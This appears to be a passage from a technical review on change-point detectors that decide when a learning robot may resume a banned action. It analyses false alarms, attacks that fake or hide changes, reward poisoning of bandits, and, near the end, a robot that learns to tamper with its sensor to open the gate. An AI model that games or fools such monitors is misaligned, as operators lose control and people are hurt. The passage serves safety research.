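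A trial is reversible if the robot can get back to where it started. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) permits a trial only if, with high probability, the system stays safe throughout and ends in a region from which it can start again. On the ramp, the robot could go up one metre and back down, then two metres, and so on. This assumes that reversing down is as safe as driving up, which may not be true on a slippery slope. Testing in stages also requires an initial estimate of safety, which the paper's method derives from known limits on how irregular the system can be. If those limits are too generous, the trials stay safe but progress is slower.

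Human approval can provide evidence before the first crossing, when the robot has none of its own. With the error rates in the earlier example, the ramp had a 4.3% chance of being safe after an alarm, and passing a human inspection raised this to 69%. If every unsafe ramp is as bad as the worn one, the expected number of falls in a full trial is then 0.49, compared with 0.97 without an inspection. The inspector has to examine the ramp, because approving every request that comes with an alarm adds no evidence.

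The theory of learning with irreversible mistakes also supports asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error works only where no mistake is catastrophic, and that high-stakes systems need a supervisor they can ask. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can ask for help and applies what it learns to similar states, its average regret per step and the share of steps at which it asks both shrink towards zero.

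But the agent in this proof faces a single unknown environment. If the environment changes, advice from before the change may be wrong, and an agent that has almost stopped asking may not find out. An alarm is therefore a good reason to start asking again. The supervisor also needs up-to-date knowledge, since someone who remembers only the worn surface will keep refusing permission.

### Closing the gate again

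A ramp that passes its trial can later wear out or ice over, so the operator also needs a rule for withdrawing permission. The simplest rule is to close the gate after any fall. If the surface becomes as bad as before, the agent falls once before the gate closes. On a good ramp, this rule closes the gate unnecessarily about once every 1,000 crossings, or 50 days.

CUSUM can run in this direction too. Each fall adds 5.3 to the score and each clean crossing subtracts 0.22. With a threshold of 9.2, the gate closes after two falls with at most six clean crossings between them. On a good ramp, this happens about once in 20 years. On a worn ramp, the robot falls a little more than twice on average before the gate closes. If an inspector can reopen the ramp within a day and the surface wears out once a year, CUSUM works about as well as closing the gate after the first fall. If a fall could injure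 someone, closing after the first fall is clearly better.

Both rules close the gate only after harm has occurred. The grip sensor can close it earlier, since at the same threshold it detects a return to the old surface in about 18 minutes, and the robot makes a trip only every 72 minutes. The operator can also set a lower threshold for closing than for opening, because a false closure loses only 0.9 per trip. Using the sensor this way assumes that it still works and that its readings represent the whole ramp.

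Following TVSafeOpt, the operator could also let permission expire after a fixed period unless new measurements renew it. For ice, that period might be one night. Expiry protects against undetected changes, but only if the operator knows roughly how fast the ramp can become dangerous.

None of these rules helps a robot that is already on the ramp when it becomes unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their method, where the safe set shrinks after a harmful change and the robot may already be outside it. They suggest sending the robot to the nearest point in the new safe set, but give no guarantee that it will get there. The warehouse robot's operator has to decide in advance whether the robot should stop, back down or continue to the top.

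The gate also has to enforce the pace of the trials. An external block that permits one slow crossing a day holds the robot to that limit even if its old habit returns. At that rate, however, the 299 crossings would take about ten months, and the ramp could change again before the trial ended.

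## False alarms that no one intended

A staged trial limits the harm from a false alarm but doesn't remove it, so the yearly harm depends on the number of false alarms. The rates calculated so far assume that the grip sensor's readings are independent, follow a normal distribution and keep the same mean for as long as the surface is worn. Real readings can violate any of these assumptions, and the detector then raises far more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

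### Correlated readings

CUSUM adds up scores as if each reading were fresh evidence. But if a film of dust takes several minutes to settle, one high reading tends to follow another, and the detector counts the same piece of luck several times. Suppose the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.5, and it halves with every further minute. The variance of a long sum of readings is then

(1 + 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 3

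times what it would be for independent readings. Each reading supplies only a third as much evidence, so a threshold of 9.2 protects about as well as a threshold of 3.1 normally would. False alarms come every few hours instead of every six weeks or so. To restore the protection, the operator has to triple the threshold, and the delay grows from 18 readings to 55.

Correlated noise can also cause false alarms in detectors from the statistical literature. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) reports that its detector, which assumes independent noise, can alarm constantly when the noise is correlated. *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence* (2019) compared several methods on simulated data, and some returned many spurious change-points when the correlation was 0.9.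 *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) finds that the standard CUSUM test still works well under milder correlation if the threshold accounts for it.

*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives an example from the global temperature record. The warming trend changed around 1974, and the record appears to show a further surge since then. Once the model includes the correlation between successive values, which is about 0.53, the later surge is no longer statistically significant. It would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

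Measuring the correlation first is difficult because frequent shifts in the mean also make neighbouring readings resemble each other. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) shows that subtracting each segment's average and then applying a conventional correlation test fails even when the analyst knows exactly where the shifts are. An operator who estimates the correlation from a record with unnoticed changes may therefore set the threshold too high and miss the resurfacing.

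### Heavy tails

CUSUM's score for the grip sensor rises in step with the reading, so a single reading of 10 adds 9.5, which is enough to cross the threshold of 9.2 and set off an alarm. With normally distributed noise, this practically never happens. If the noise instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, a reading large enough to cross the threshold alone arrives about once every three days. Doubling the threshold to 18.4 lengthens this interval to only about three weeks, whereas with normally distributed noise it puts false alarms at least 190 years apart.

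The learning methods' guarantees don't cover noise like this. Gerogiannis and colleagues assume tails at least as light as those of a normal distribution. Li and colleagues allow exponential tails, which are still lighter than the tails of this noise. DARLING's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they can't include outliers, but a physical sensor's readings have no such limit.

The simplest remedy is to cap how much each reading can add to the score. With a cap of 2, an alarm needs at least five high readings. With normal noise, the cap delays detection of a real resurfacing by only about one reading.

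### Cycles and faulty sensors

Suppose drier afternoon air in the warehouse raises the mean reading on the worn surface from 0 to 0.8 for four hours. CUSUM then climbs by 0.3 per reading and raises an alarm within about half an hour, every afternoon. Grip may really be better then, but nobody has repaired the ramp, and by evening it is as slippery as before.

Whether a regular variation counts as a change depends on what the detector treats as normal. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shift as a change in the rule that generates the data. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every observation differs from the last, but there is no shift until the rule changes. Readings that rise every afternoon also follow a fixed rule, so an operator with a good model of the daily cycle can remove the false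 alarms by comparing each reading with the usual one for that hour. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) tested a detector on data that followed a sine wave. When the wave was slow, the detector fitted the wrong noise model in roughly half of the simulations without a change, and it then gave more false positives.

A sensor fault can raise the readings without affecting grip. If the grip sensor drifts upward by 0.01 a day, CUSUM at a threshold of 9.2 will probably raise an alarm within two weeks, when the drift is still less than 0.15. Under the taxonomy, this is a real shift because the mechanism that turns states into observations has changed, so the alarm is false only if it is taken to mean that the ramp has changed.

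The observations alone may not show which mechanism changed. In one of the taxonomy's examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later, that probability drops to 0.3, and at the same time somebody mirrors the agent's camera. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it can't detect either change until it moves. The taxonomy leaves open how to trace an observed effect back to its source.

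A second sensor helps with both cycles and faults. The operator can put it on a worn patch that no crew will resurface and monitor the difference between the two readings. Dry air raises both readings, so its effect cancels out. Drift in one sensor still shows up in the difference, but the operator can see which sensor's reading has changed. If the sensors' noise is independent, the difference has twice the variance, so the detection delay doubles to about 37 readings.

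### When the agent's own learning changes its data

As an agent learns, its behavior changes, which changes where it goes and what it observes. For example, a robot might work in a dry aisle and a wet yard. At each step, it chooses where to be next and always gets there. It slips on 1% of its steps in the aisle and 10% in the yard. At first it chooses the yard half the time, but after a routine policy update it does so only one time in ten.

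| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Slips per 100 steps, overall | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| From the aisle, next place is the yard | 50% | 10% |
| Slips per 100 steps in the aisle | 1 | 1 |
| Slips per 100 steps in the yard | 10 | 10 |
| From the aisle, next place is the yard when the robot chooses it | 100% | 100% |

The overall slip rate falls by almost two thirds, although neither floor has changed. A CUSUM test designed for a drop of this size would raise an alarm after about 560 steps. A gate that relied on this test would reopen the ramp because the robot had learned to avoid the yard.

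The rows that stay constant show how to avoid these false alarms. Separating the data by state is enough for the slip rates, but the second row still changes because the robot's next place also depends on its action. The detector therefore has to condition on both state and action, as DARLING and the restarted Bayesian method of Alami and colleagues do. Li and colleagues' test on the optimal Q-function also avoids treating shifts in the agent's policy or the states it visits as a change.

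Detectors that compare rewards or behaviour as a whole lack this protection. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to tell recent sequences of rewards from slightly older ones, and declare a change if the network separates them too well. They justify this by noting that with a fixed policy, a change in the environment's dynamics alters the rewards. But the agent keeps updating its policy while the detector runs, so its own learning can also change the rewards. In their system, a false alarm affects only which stored experiences the agent replays, and when the environment stayed the same, the agent did about as well as its competitors. A false alarm would be much more dangerous if it lifted a ban. MORPHIN's test on total reward and BADA's test on behaviour have the same weakness.

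Conditioning works only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. If the yard has a wet corner and a dry one, but the robot records both as "yard", a new policy that sends it to the dry corner more often will lower the yard's slip rate too. Li and colleagues suggest combining measurements from several successive steps into one state, which helps if those measurements reveal which corner the robot is in.

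### False alarms over a year and across many streams

False alarms occur even when every assumption holds. At one per 10,000 readings and one reading a minute, the operator should expect up to about 53 a year. By Siegmund's approximation, CUSUM with a threshold of 9.2 would produce closer to eight. If each false alarm starts a full-speed trial that ends at the first fall, 53 false alarms would cause about 53 falls. A robot that ignored the detector and crossed the worn ramp once a day would fall 73 times a year.

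A longer average wait makes false alarms rarer but doesn't reduce the error when one occurs. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if the user stops and reports at the first alarm on unchanged data, everything in the report is wrong, whether the average wait was 100 readings or 10,000. A gate always acts at the moment of an alarm, so if the ramp hasn't changed, the gate is acting on a false alarm.

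More data streams mean more chances for a false alarm. DARLING monitors 4,400 of them in the earlier example with 10 locations, 4 actions and 10 steps. If each has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 over some period and the streams are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9999^4,400 = 0.36

DARLING's streams aren't independent, because each observed transition adds a 1 to one history and a 0 to nine others. The probability of at least one false alarm could differ from 36%, but it can't exceed 44%, the sum of the separate probabilities.

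### Correcting for many tests

The standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of streams. For a detector like CUSUM, this raises the threshold by the logarithm of that number, which is 8.4 for 4,400 streams. If every stream is as informative as the grip sensor, detection takes 17 more samples.

Collecting 17 grip readings takes 17 minutes, but some streams receive new samples very slowly. In the earlier example of DARLING's probing, 17 more samples would take almost 19 years.

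Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to how long monitoring lasts, a measure they call error over patience. The user divides a chosen error budget by the expected duration. A budget of 1% over a year of minute-by-minute readings gives about 1 in 53 million. The user then runs one detector per stream and corrects for the number of streams. The table shows what this means for streams like the grip sensor's.

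| Streams that can open the gate | Threshold | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8 | 36 |
| 110 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 4,400 | 26.2 | 52 |

The middle row is the useful one for a gate, because only 110 of the streams concern the ramp. Ignoring the other 4,290 reduces the correction the gate needs and avoids alarms unrelated to the ramp.

Another of their procedures, based on the Benjamini–Hochberg method, lowers the threshold when several streams show evidence of change together. It limits the expected proportion of reports that are false, not the number of false reports. In their simulations, it detected more real changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM procedure adjusted for monitoring time. But the procedure has a serious drawback for a gate. If the crew replaces the lift, dozens of lift streams change at once, and the threshold for the ramp's streams falls too. One false report about the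 ramp leads to a fall, but among 50 true reports about the lift it counts as only a 2% error.

Some detectors pool weak evidence from all the streams and raise a single alarm. This can be faster, but the gate requires identifying which stream changed, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that this can take more evidence. Pooling also helps least when few streams change, as when a crew resurfaces one ramp. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) shows that even the shortest possible delay then grows quickly with the total number of streams.

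### A detector on real workloads

Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, studied how detection works with messier data. Their framework for computer systems is now several years old, but it has most of the parts of a gate:

1. An environment detector sorts current conditions into types, using a few features that the designer picks.
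2. When a new type appears, the agent explores once and then stops.
3. The agent keeps a separate policy for each type, so it doesn't forget the others.
4. A safety monitor hands control to a simple default policy when the system gets into trouble.

The first case study simulated ten servers that answer web requests. When an answer is slow, the system can send a duplicate request to another server. This can save time, but too many duplicates clog the queues. Every half second, the agent chose how long to wait before duplicating, from 3 to 300 milliseconds, or turned duplication off. The requests came from one day's records of a real web service in 2018, and the simulation made one job in ten take ten times as long. The safety monitor turned duplication off when any queue passed 50 jobs, and returned control to the agent when every queue was below 3 jobs.

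Without the monitor, delays during exploration were up to ten times the worst delays with it. In some runs the agent never learned, and queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs. Once the queues were that long, every request exceeded the longest waiting time and got a duplicate, which made the queues even longer.

The detector used the rate and size of incoming jobs. On a workload that changed smoothly over 24 hours, the framework did up to twice as well as an agent with a single policy, and 22% better on average. It also did better on a workload with frequent abrupt changes.

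Hamadanian and colleagues compared their own detector with the general-purpose detector of Alegre and colleagues, which learns to predict the next state and declares a change when its predictions fail. At its default settings, the general-purpose detector created hundreds of models. The researchers raised its threshold from the default (100 or 300) to 300,000 so that it created about as many models as theirs. Even then, it misclassified the smooth workload and created new models at random on the abrupt one. Its very low theoretical false-alarm rate depends on accurate predictions, but these workloads were noisy, strongly correlated over time and often changed again before the detector could settle.

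The comparison somewhat favours the framework, because the researchers fitted its detector to the same records they tested it on. They also knew in advance which features mattered. An operator has a similar advantage only if they know why the banned action did harm, for example that grip determines falls.

In the second case study, a server chose the quality of each piece of a streamed video. The audience changes over the day, with more children in the morning and more adults at night, so connection speeds change too. The researchers simulated five groups of users and switched between them. At first, the agent chose the quality only when the viewer had plenty of video stored, and a standard algorithm chose it otherwise. Without this safeguard, early exploration paused the video for as long as the video lasted. The agent with separate policies did about as well as one with a policy trained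 for each group in advance, and better than the standard algorithm. An agent with a single policy did not beat that algorithm.

In the server experiments, the detector could be wrong 10% of the time without hurting performance. These mistakes did little harm because a poor choice lasted briefly and the queues could drain afterwards. A fall from the ramp can't be undone. One-off exploration also becomes dangerous if false alarms keep producing "new" environments. In the earlier example, an exploration phase on the worn ramp caused about ten falls, so 200 spurious environments would cause about 2,000.

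The false-alarm rate in more recent tests on real data is uncertain because nobody knows when the true changes happened. Li and colleagues' test generally kept false alarms near 5% in simulations. At that rate, testing the three specialties in the Intern Health Study would produce at least one false alarm 14% of the time even if nothing had changed, so the changes the test found in two of them may not be real.

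### One false opening against many correct refusals

Suppose the gate wrongly opens on one unchanged day in 1,000. Over 1,000 unchanged days, there is a 63% chance that it opens at least once. Correct refusals only keep the ban in place, so they don't make up for a false opening, which lets the robot cross and learn from the results.

If the robot's first few crossings go well by luck and it learns from them, its old habit may return. Closing the gate then stops the crossings but leaves the changed policy in place. The robot now prefers the ramp, and only the gate keeps it off. Before the gate was opened, the robot also avoided the ramp on its own. The operator can save a copy of the policy before each trial and restore it if the trial fails, which undoes the relearning but not any falls that happened during the trial.

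## Apparent changes staged by an attacker

Accidental false alarms come at random times, so an operator can estimate how many to expect and set the threshold accordingly. But an attacker can choose when to cause a false alarm. For instance, a contractor who skipped the resurfacing job might want the worn ramp to pass as repaired.

An attacker may be able to alter the agent's observations, such as the grip sensor's readings, or its rewards. Someone with access to the warehouse can also change the environment itself, perhaps by laying rough matting on the ramp until the robot has finished its trial. The alarm then correctly detects a change, but the ramp becomes dangerous again once the matting is gone.

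Attackers also differ in how much they can change and what they know. One may control a fixed share of the readings, while another controls all of them for an hour. Some know the detector's threshold, or learn the agent's choice before altering its reward. Every guarantee against attack applies only to attackers within the limits it states.

The attacker may want to make the gate open while the ramp is still worn, or to hide a hazard that has returned since the gate opened. The operator can't prevent both by adjusting one threshold. A higher threshold makes an alarm harder to fake, but if it also decides when the gate closes, a real hazard goes unnoticed for longer.

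### Controlling a share of the readings

Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, study an attacker who controls a fraction of the data. They extend a model by the statistician Peter Huber, in which each reading has the distribution

(1 − ε) × F + ε × H

Here F is the genuine distribution, H is whatever the attacker chooses, and ε is the attacker's share, which must be below one half. In Li and Yu's version, H can differ from one reading to the next.

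Suppose the attacker controls 10% of the grip sensor's readings on the worn surface, where the genuine mean is 0, and sets them all to 10. The overall mean rises to 1, the same as on a new surface, and larger values would move it further. The median rises to at most 0.14, the point with 56% (0.5/0.9) of the genuine readings below it, however large the corrupted readings are. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest readings before averaging, also limits the shift. In the table, it drops a share equal to ε from each end.

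| Share corrupted | Mean, if corrupted readings are 10 | Median, at most | Trimmed mean, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Li and Yu prove that if the operator knows only that the genuine noise has a standard deviation of at most σ, no method can reliably locate a shift smaller than 2√ε × σ. For ε = 0.1, that limit is 0.63σ, and more data doesn't lower it. When ε is very small, the attacker makes locating a shift no harder than ordinary noise already does. With 5,000 readings and changes at least 1,250 readings apart, this holds for ε up to roughly 0.7%, ignoring constants.

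Their construction for normal noise shows how an attacker can hide a change completely. On the worn surface, the attacker supplies some high readings typical of a new surface, and on the new surface, some low readings typical of a worn one. For the grip sensor, the two streams become identical in distribution when the attacker supplies 28% of the readings. No test can then tell the surfaces apart, just as no test could separate the two warehouses whose robots never crossed. The median is as good as any method here, because the attacker needs the same 28% to push it to 0.5, halfway between the two surfaces.

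Li and Yu's own procedure, ARC, takes a finished record and, at each point, compares a robust average of the readings in a window before the point with a robust average of those in a window after it. To compute each average, ARC randomly splits the window's readings into two halves, finds the shortest interval that contains most of one half, and averages the readings from the other half that fall inside that interval. It reports a change where the difference between the two averages exceeds a threshold and is larger than at nearby points.

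If the genuine mean stays constant, then with high probability ARC reports no change, whatever values the attacker inserts. If the mean changes, ARC finds the right number of changes and locates each one to within about two window lengths. The guarantee requires ε to be below about a quarter, the shifts to be large enough for that ε, and the changes to be far apart. The operator must also know ε and σ.

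Each simulated record had 5,000 readings with a standard deviation of 1. For the fake change, the genuine mean stayed the same, but the corrupted readings were −3 in the first half and 3 in the second. For the hidden change, the genuine mean rose by 1.2 halfway through, and the corrupted readings kept the overall average constant. The table shows how many of 100 runs gave the right number of changes.

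| Method | Fake change, 5% corrupted | Fake change, 10% corrupted | Fake change, 20% corrupted | Hidden change, 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85 | 83 | 62 | 47 |
| Robust CUSUM-type test | 97 | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Biweight method, which limits the effect of outliers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PELT, a standard method without protection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four methods, only ARC resisted the stronger fake changes, but the robust CUSUM-type test was better at finding the hidden change. With 10% of the readings corrupted, ARC still reported a false change in 17 runs, which is far too often for a gate when real changes are rare. ARC is also slow, since a window of 170 readings takes nearly three hours to fill at one reading a minute.

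A single attack can both stage a fake change and hide real ones. Li and Yu altered 150 daily readings in almost four years of air-pollution data from Beijing. Two competing methods had found two changes in the original data, but in the altered data they reported only the fake one. A version of ARC that estimates ε itself still found the original two in 753 of 1,000 runs.

In this model, the corrupted readings are scattered over time. An attacker who can choose which readings to alter needs far fewer to trigger an alarm. Even if the operator caps each reading's score at 2, five high readings in a row, or 0.35% of a day's total, are enough.

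### Fake data that agree with each other

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) examines a similar difference in programs that classify a stream of examples. Scattered false examples mostly slow a program's adaptation to real changes. False examples that agree with each other can look like a new state of the world, so they can cause a false alarm or cancel out a real change.

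They attacked 12 data streams of one million to almost ten million examples, and used five standard detectors to tell a classifier when to adapt. When they mislabeled up to 25% of the examples, accuracy often fell almost to that of random guessing. They then inserted up to 100 consistent fake groups of 250 examples each, at most 2.5% of any stream. With every standard detector, the classifier ended up worse than random guessing.

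Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector resisted the attacks much better than the standard detectors. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct recent data and monitors changes in the reconstruction error. To resist attack, it reduces the influence of unusual examples and switches off inputs that look like noise. Without these protections, it did only slightly better than the standard detectors. But the experiments measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often each detector raised a false alarm, and the attacks weren't designed to exploit the new detector's weaknesses.

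An outlier filter does little to protect a gate from this kind of attack, because the staged readings agree with each other, as would readings from a ramp that really was resurfaced. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that real changes tend to show up more and more in the data, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of it. A gate could use that difference by waiting, provided the attacker can't keep up the attack for that long.

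### Changes in a detector's blind spot

A detector can miss a real change even when none of its data are false. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, study detectors that compare the data in two time windows. Such a detector misses a change if every pair of windows it compares has the same overall distribution, even though the distribution varies within each window. They prove that with unlimited data the detector misses no other changes, provided its measure of difference is zero only for identical distributions.

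Suppose a detector restarts when the gate opens, and compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before. From then on, an attacker wets the ramp every night, so it is icy for the same six hours each day. Every 24-hour window contains 18 dry hours and six icy ones, so the detector never raises an alarm, although the ramp is dangerous for a quarter of the time.

Adding a second detector with seven-hour windows would leave only patterns that repeat every hour undetected. Comparing recent data with all earlier data also helps, because the detector can then miss only changes within its initial reference period. Detectors that search for any change inside a single window avoid this kind of attack. Hinder and colleagues tested their predictions on five kinds of artificial data with five window schemes, and the results matched in 24 of the 25 combinations.

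The blind spot can also be useful. In data from a water network, one-day windows detected the weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected a leak. An operator could similarly use one-day windows to ignore the daily rise in grip from dry afternoon air, but the detector would then also miss a hazard that follows a daily pattern.

### Staying below the false-alarm limit

An attacker who knows how rarely the operator accepts false alarms can hide a hazard by making it small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for a version of CUSUM that monitors a signal continuously. If the signal's mean shifts by μ standard deviations and the threshold is h, then

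mean time to a false alarm = (2/μ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

mean delay = (2/μ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

With a fixed shift, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the required mean time to a false alarm. But if the attacker shrinks the shift to 1/√γ, the delay becomes about 0.563γ, more than half the mean time to a false alarm. The table applies the formulas to the grip sensor, with time in minutes. Damage is the shift multiplied by the delay.

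| Mean time to a false alarm | Shift | Delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 minutes | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 |
| 10,000 minutes | 0.01 | 3.9 days | 56 |
| 1,000,000 minutes | 1 | 24 minutes | 24 |
| 1,000,000 minutes | 0.001 | 13 months | 563 |

For very large γ, a shift of order 1/√γ also does the most damage. In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the delay grows in the same way when readings arrive one at a time. They also extend the result to attackers who change both the mean and the spread of the readings.

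These attacks matter less for the ramp, because a very small change may leave it safe. Suppose the fall probability rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.2 as the mean reading drops from 1 to 0. A drop of 0.01 raises the fall probability to 0.003, which is within the limit of 0.01. To break the limit, the attacker needs a drop of at least 0.045. A detector tuned to that drop finds it in about 28 hours if γ is 10,000 minutes, and in about four days if γ is a million minutes. The operator can therefore tune the gate-closing detector to the smallest change that would break the safety limit.

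### Steering the learner through its rewards

An attacker can also alter the agent's rewards without touching its sensors. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) studies an attacker who sees each action and can change the reward before the agent receives it. The attacker can make any good bandit algorithm take a chosen inferior action in most rounds, without knowing which algorithm it is. The total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

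The attacker needs so little tampering because it can leave the chosen action's rewards alone and make the others look worse. A good learner rarely tries actions that look worse, so the attacker rarely has to intervene. Suppose nothing blocks the worn ramp, which is worth −19, and the attacker lowers each reward for the long way from 0 to −20. If the robot tries the long way about 10 × log t times by trip t, the attacker alters about 89 rewards in a year of 7,300 trips. The robot crosses the ramp on the other 7,211 trips and falls about 1,440 times.

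An attacker who can alter stored data before the agent's next update doesn't need to act in real time. Liu and Shroff show that for two common algorithms, UCB and epsilon-greedy, the smallest change the attack needs is the solution of a standard optimisation problem. By contrast, earlier researchers had found algorithms that resist an attacker who must alter the rewards before the agent chooses. Keeping the agent's choices secret until its rewards are safely recorded therefore deprives the attacker of an important advantage.

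*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for altered rewards. After each use of an action, the test computes a confidence interval around that action's average reward so far. It reports an attack if an action's intervals do not all overlap. When rewards keep a fixed distribution, the chance of a false report is at most δ.

With two actions, a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.01, the interval after the first reward extends 3.6 in either direction. An attacker can change rewards within that margin without being detected, though a high first reward leaves less room to push the average down. Wang and colleagues show that for UCB1 (a standard form of UCB) and epsilon-greedy, an attack that evades the test succeeds only under certain conditions, which depend partly on the first reward. But they also construct algorithms against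 which such an attack nearly always succeeds.

The test is harder to use when the world can change. A broken lift lowers the rewards on the long way just as an attacker would, and resurfacing the ramp changes the rewards there. The test would report an attack in both cases. A gate can treat the report as a reason to inspect, but not as evidence of who or what caused the shift.

An external block still keeps a robot off the ramp when false rewards mislead its learner, unless the gate that controls the block relies on the same rewards and lifts it.

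### Which attackers each defence stops

The four defences in the table work against different attackers. The delays are for a real resurfacing that shifts the grip sensor's mean by 1, with a CUSUM threshold of 9.2.

| Defence before opening | Attacker it stops | Attacker who can still succeed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians of small groups of readings | Alters well under 28% of readings, scattered over time | Alters many readings in a row | About 10 minutes, plus the time to fill a group |
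| Two independent sensors that must agree | Controls one sensor | Controls both sensors | About 5 minutes |
| A week of confirmation | Has access for only a few days | Has lasting access | 7 days |
| Inspection by a person | Alters only data | Alters the ramp, or misleads the inspector | Perhaps a day |

The median adds about ten minutes to the delay because it needs about 57% more readings than the mean for the same accuracy. If the attacker's share might be close to 28%, the operator also has to raise the threshold, which lengthens the delay further.

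A sensible rule for two sensors is to open the gate only when both indicate a new surface and to close it when either indicates a hazard. Opening the gate then has to wait for the slower sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can keep the gate shut, at a loss of 18 a day, but can't open it alone or hide a hazard from the other sensor. The sensors need separate power, networks and maintenance, or one break-in could give an attacker control of both.

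Waiting a week forgoes 126, about as much as the robot loses on average in seven crossings of the worn ramp. That is a small loss if staged alarms are likely, but waiting uses up most of the benefit when the safe period lasts only a little longer than a week. Waiting for confirmation before closing the gate would be a mistake, because the robot would keep crossing in the meantime. Checks at random hours are more useful for deciding when to close it. If the ramp is icy for six hours every night, ten such checks have a 94% chance of finding the ice at least once.

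An inspector who measures the grip with a separate instrument doesn't depend on the sensor or the reward log. But Korycki and Krawczyk warn that fake changes can use up an expert's time even if the expert recognises every one. Repeated alarms also give the attacker more chances to get an unsafe ramp passed. If the inspector wrongly passes 2% of unsafe ramps and the mistakes are independent, 50 staged alarms have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong pass. After several rejected alarms, the operator should therefore look for tampering and require stronger evidence before opening the gate.

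A staged trial further protects against false data, because the robot's first slow crossing takes place on the real surface. It doesn't protect against the contractor's matting, because the sensor readings, the inspection and the trial can all correctly show that the ramp is safe while the matting is there. To detect when the matting is removed, the operator has to keep measuring grip after the gate opens.

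## Agents that can cause or misjudge the change themselves

The contractor gains from a false alarm, and so may the robot. Suppose the robot's reward leaves out falls, giving 1 for each crossing and 0 for each trip by the long way. At 20 trips a day for 100 days, an open gate yields 2,000. If the robot can open the gate by disturbing the grip sensor, and loses 50 in reward to the time this takes, it maximizes its reward by doing so and earns 1,950. On the worn surface, those 2,000 crossings would cause about 400 falls and a loss of 38,000 by the operator's figures.

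Interference needs only a 2.5% chance of success to be worthwhile for the agent, so even if an operator foiled 19 attempts in 20, each attempt would still be worth 50 on average.

If the robot bumps the sensor by chance and earns more reward afterwards, training makes bumping more likely, even if the robot has no plan or concept of a gate. When an agent's learning shifts its data by accident, any false alarm is a by-product, but here the false alarm leads to the reward.

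The incentive depends on three conditions. The robot must be able to affect the evidence, so putting the sensor out of its reach removes the problem. The discount factor must also be high enough. If it is γ per trip and the gate opens at once, the later crossings are worth γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 50 only when γ is above about 0.98. If the gate takes three days to open, the threshold rises to about 0.99. The robot must also learn from the gate's response. If the operator freezes the policy before installing the gate, training never rewards the robot for opening it.

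Counting falls in full in the reward would also help, but their absence from it may be the reason the operator needed a ban.

### Short-sighted learners that still shift their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that making the robot short-sighted is a less reliable fix than it looks. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own data. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. It becomes a problem when a learner improves its score through a shift that its designers did not intend.

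An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn it. A short-sighted learner can leave an incentive present but hidden, and a small change to the training method may then reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether an agent will cause the change itself. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

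| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. The agents had a discount factor of 0, so they should have defected every time. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now for a better situation later, like a robot that spends 50 on the sensor.

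Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though each one still optimised only its current reward. Selection favours learners whose earlier actions put them in a good position. An operator who trains 20 short-sighted robots and keeps copying the ones with the most reward applies the same kind of selection.

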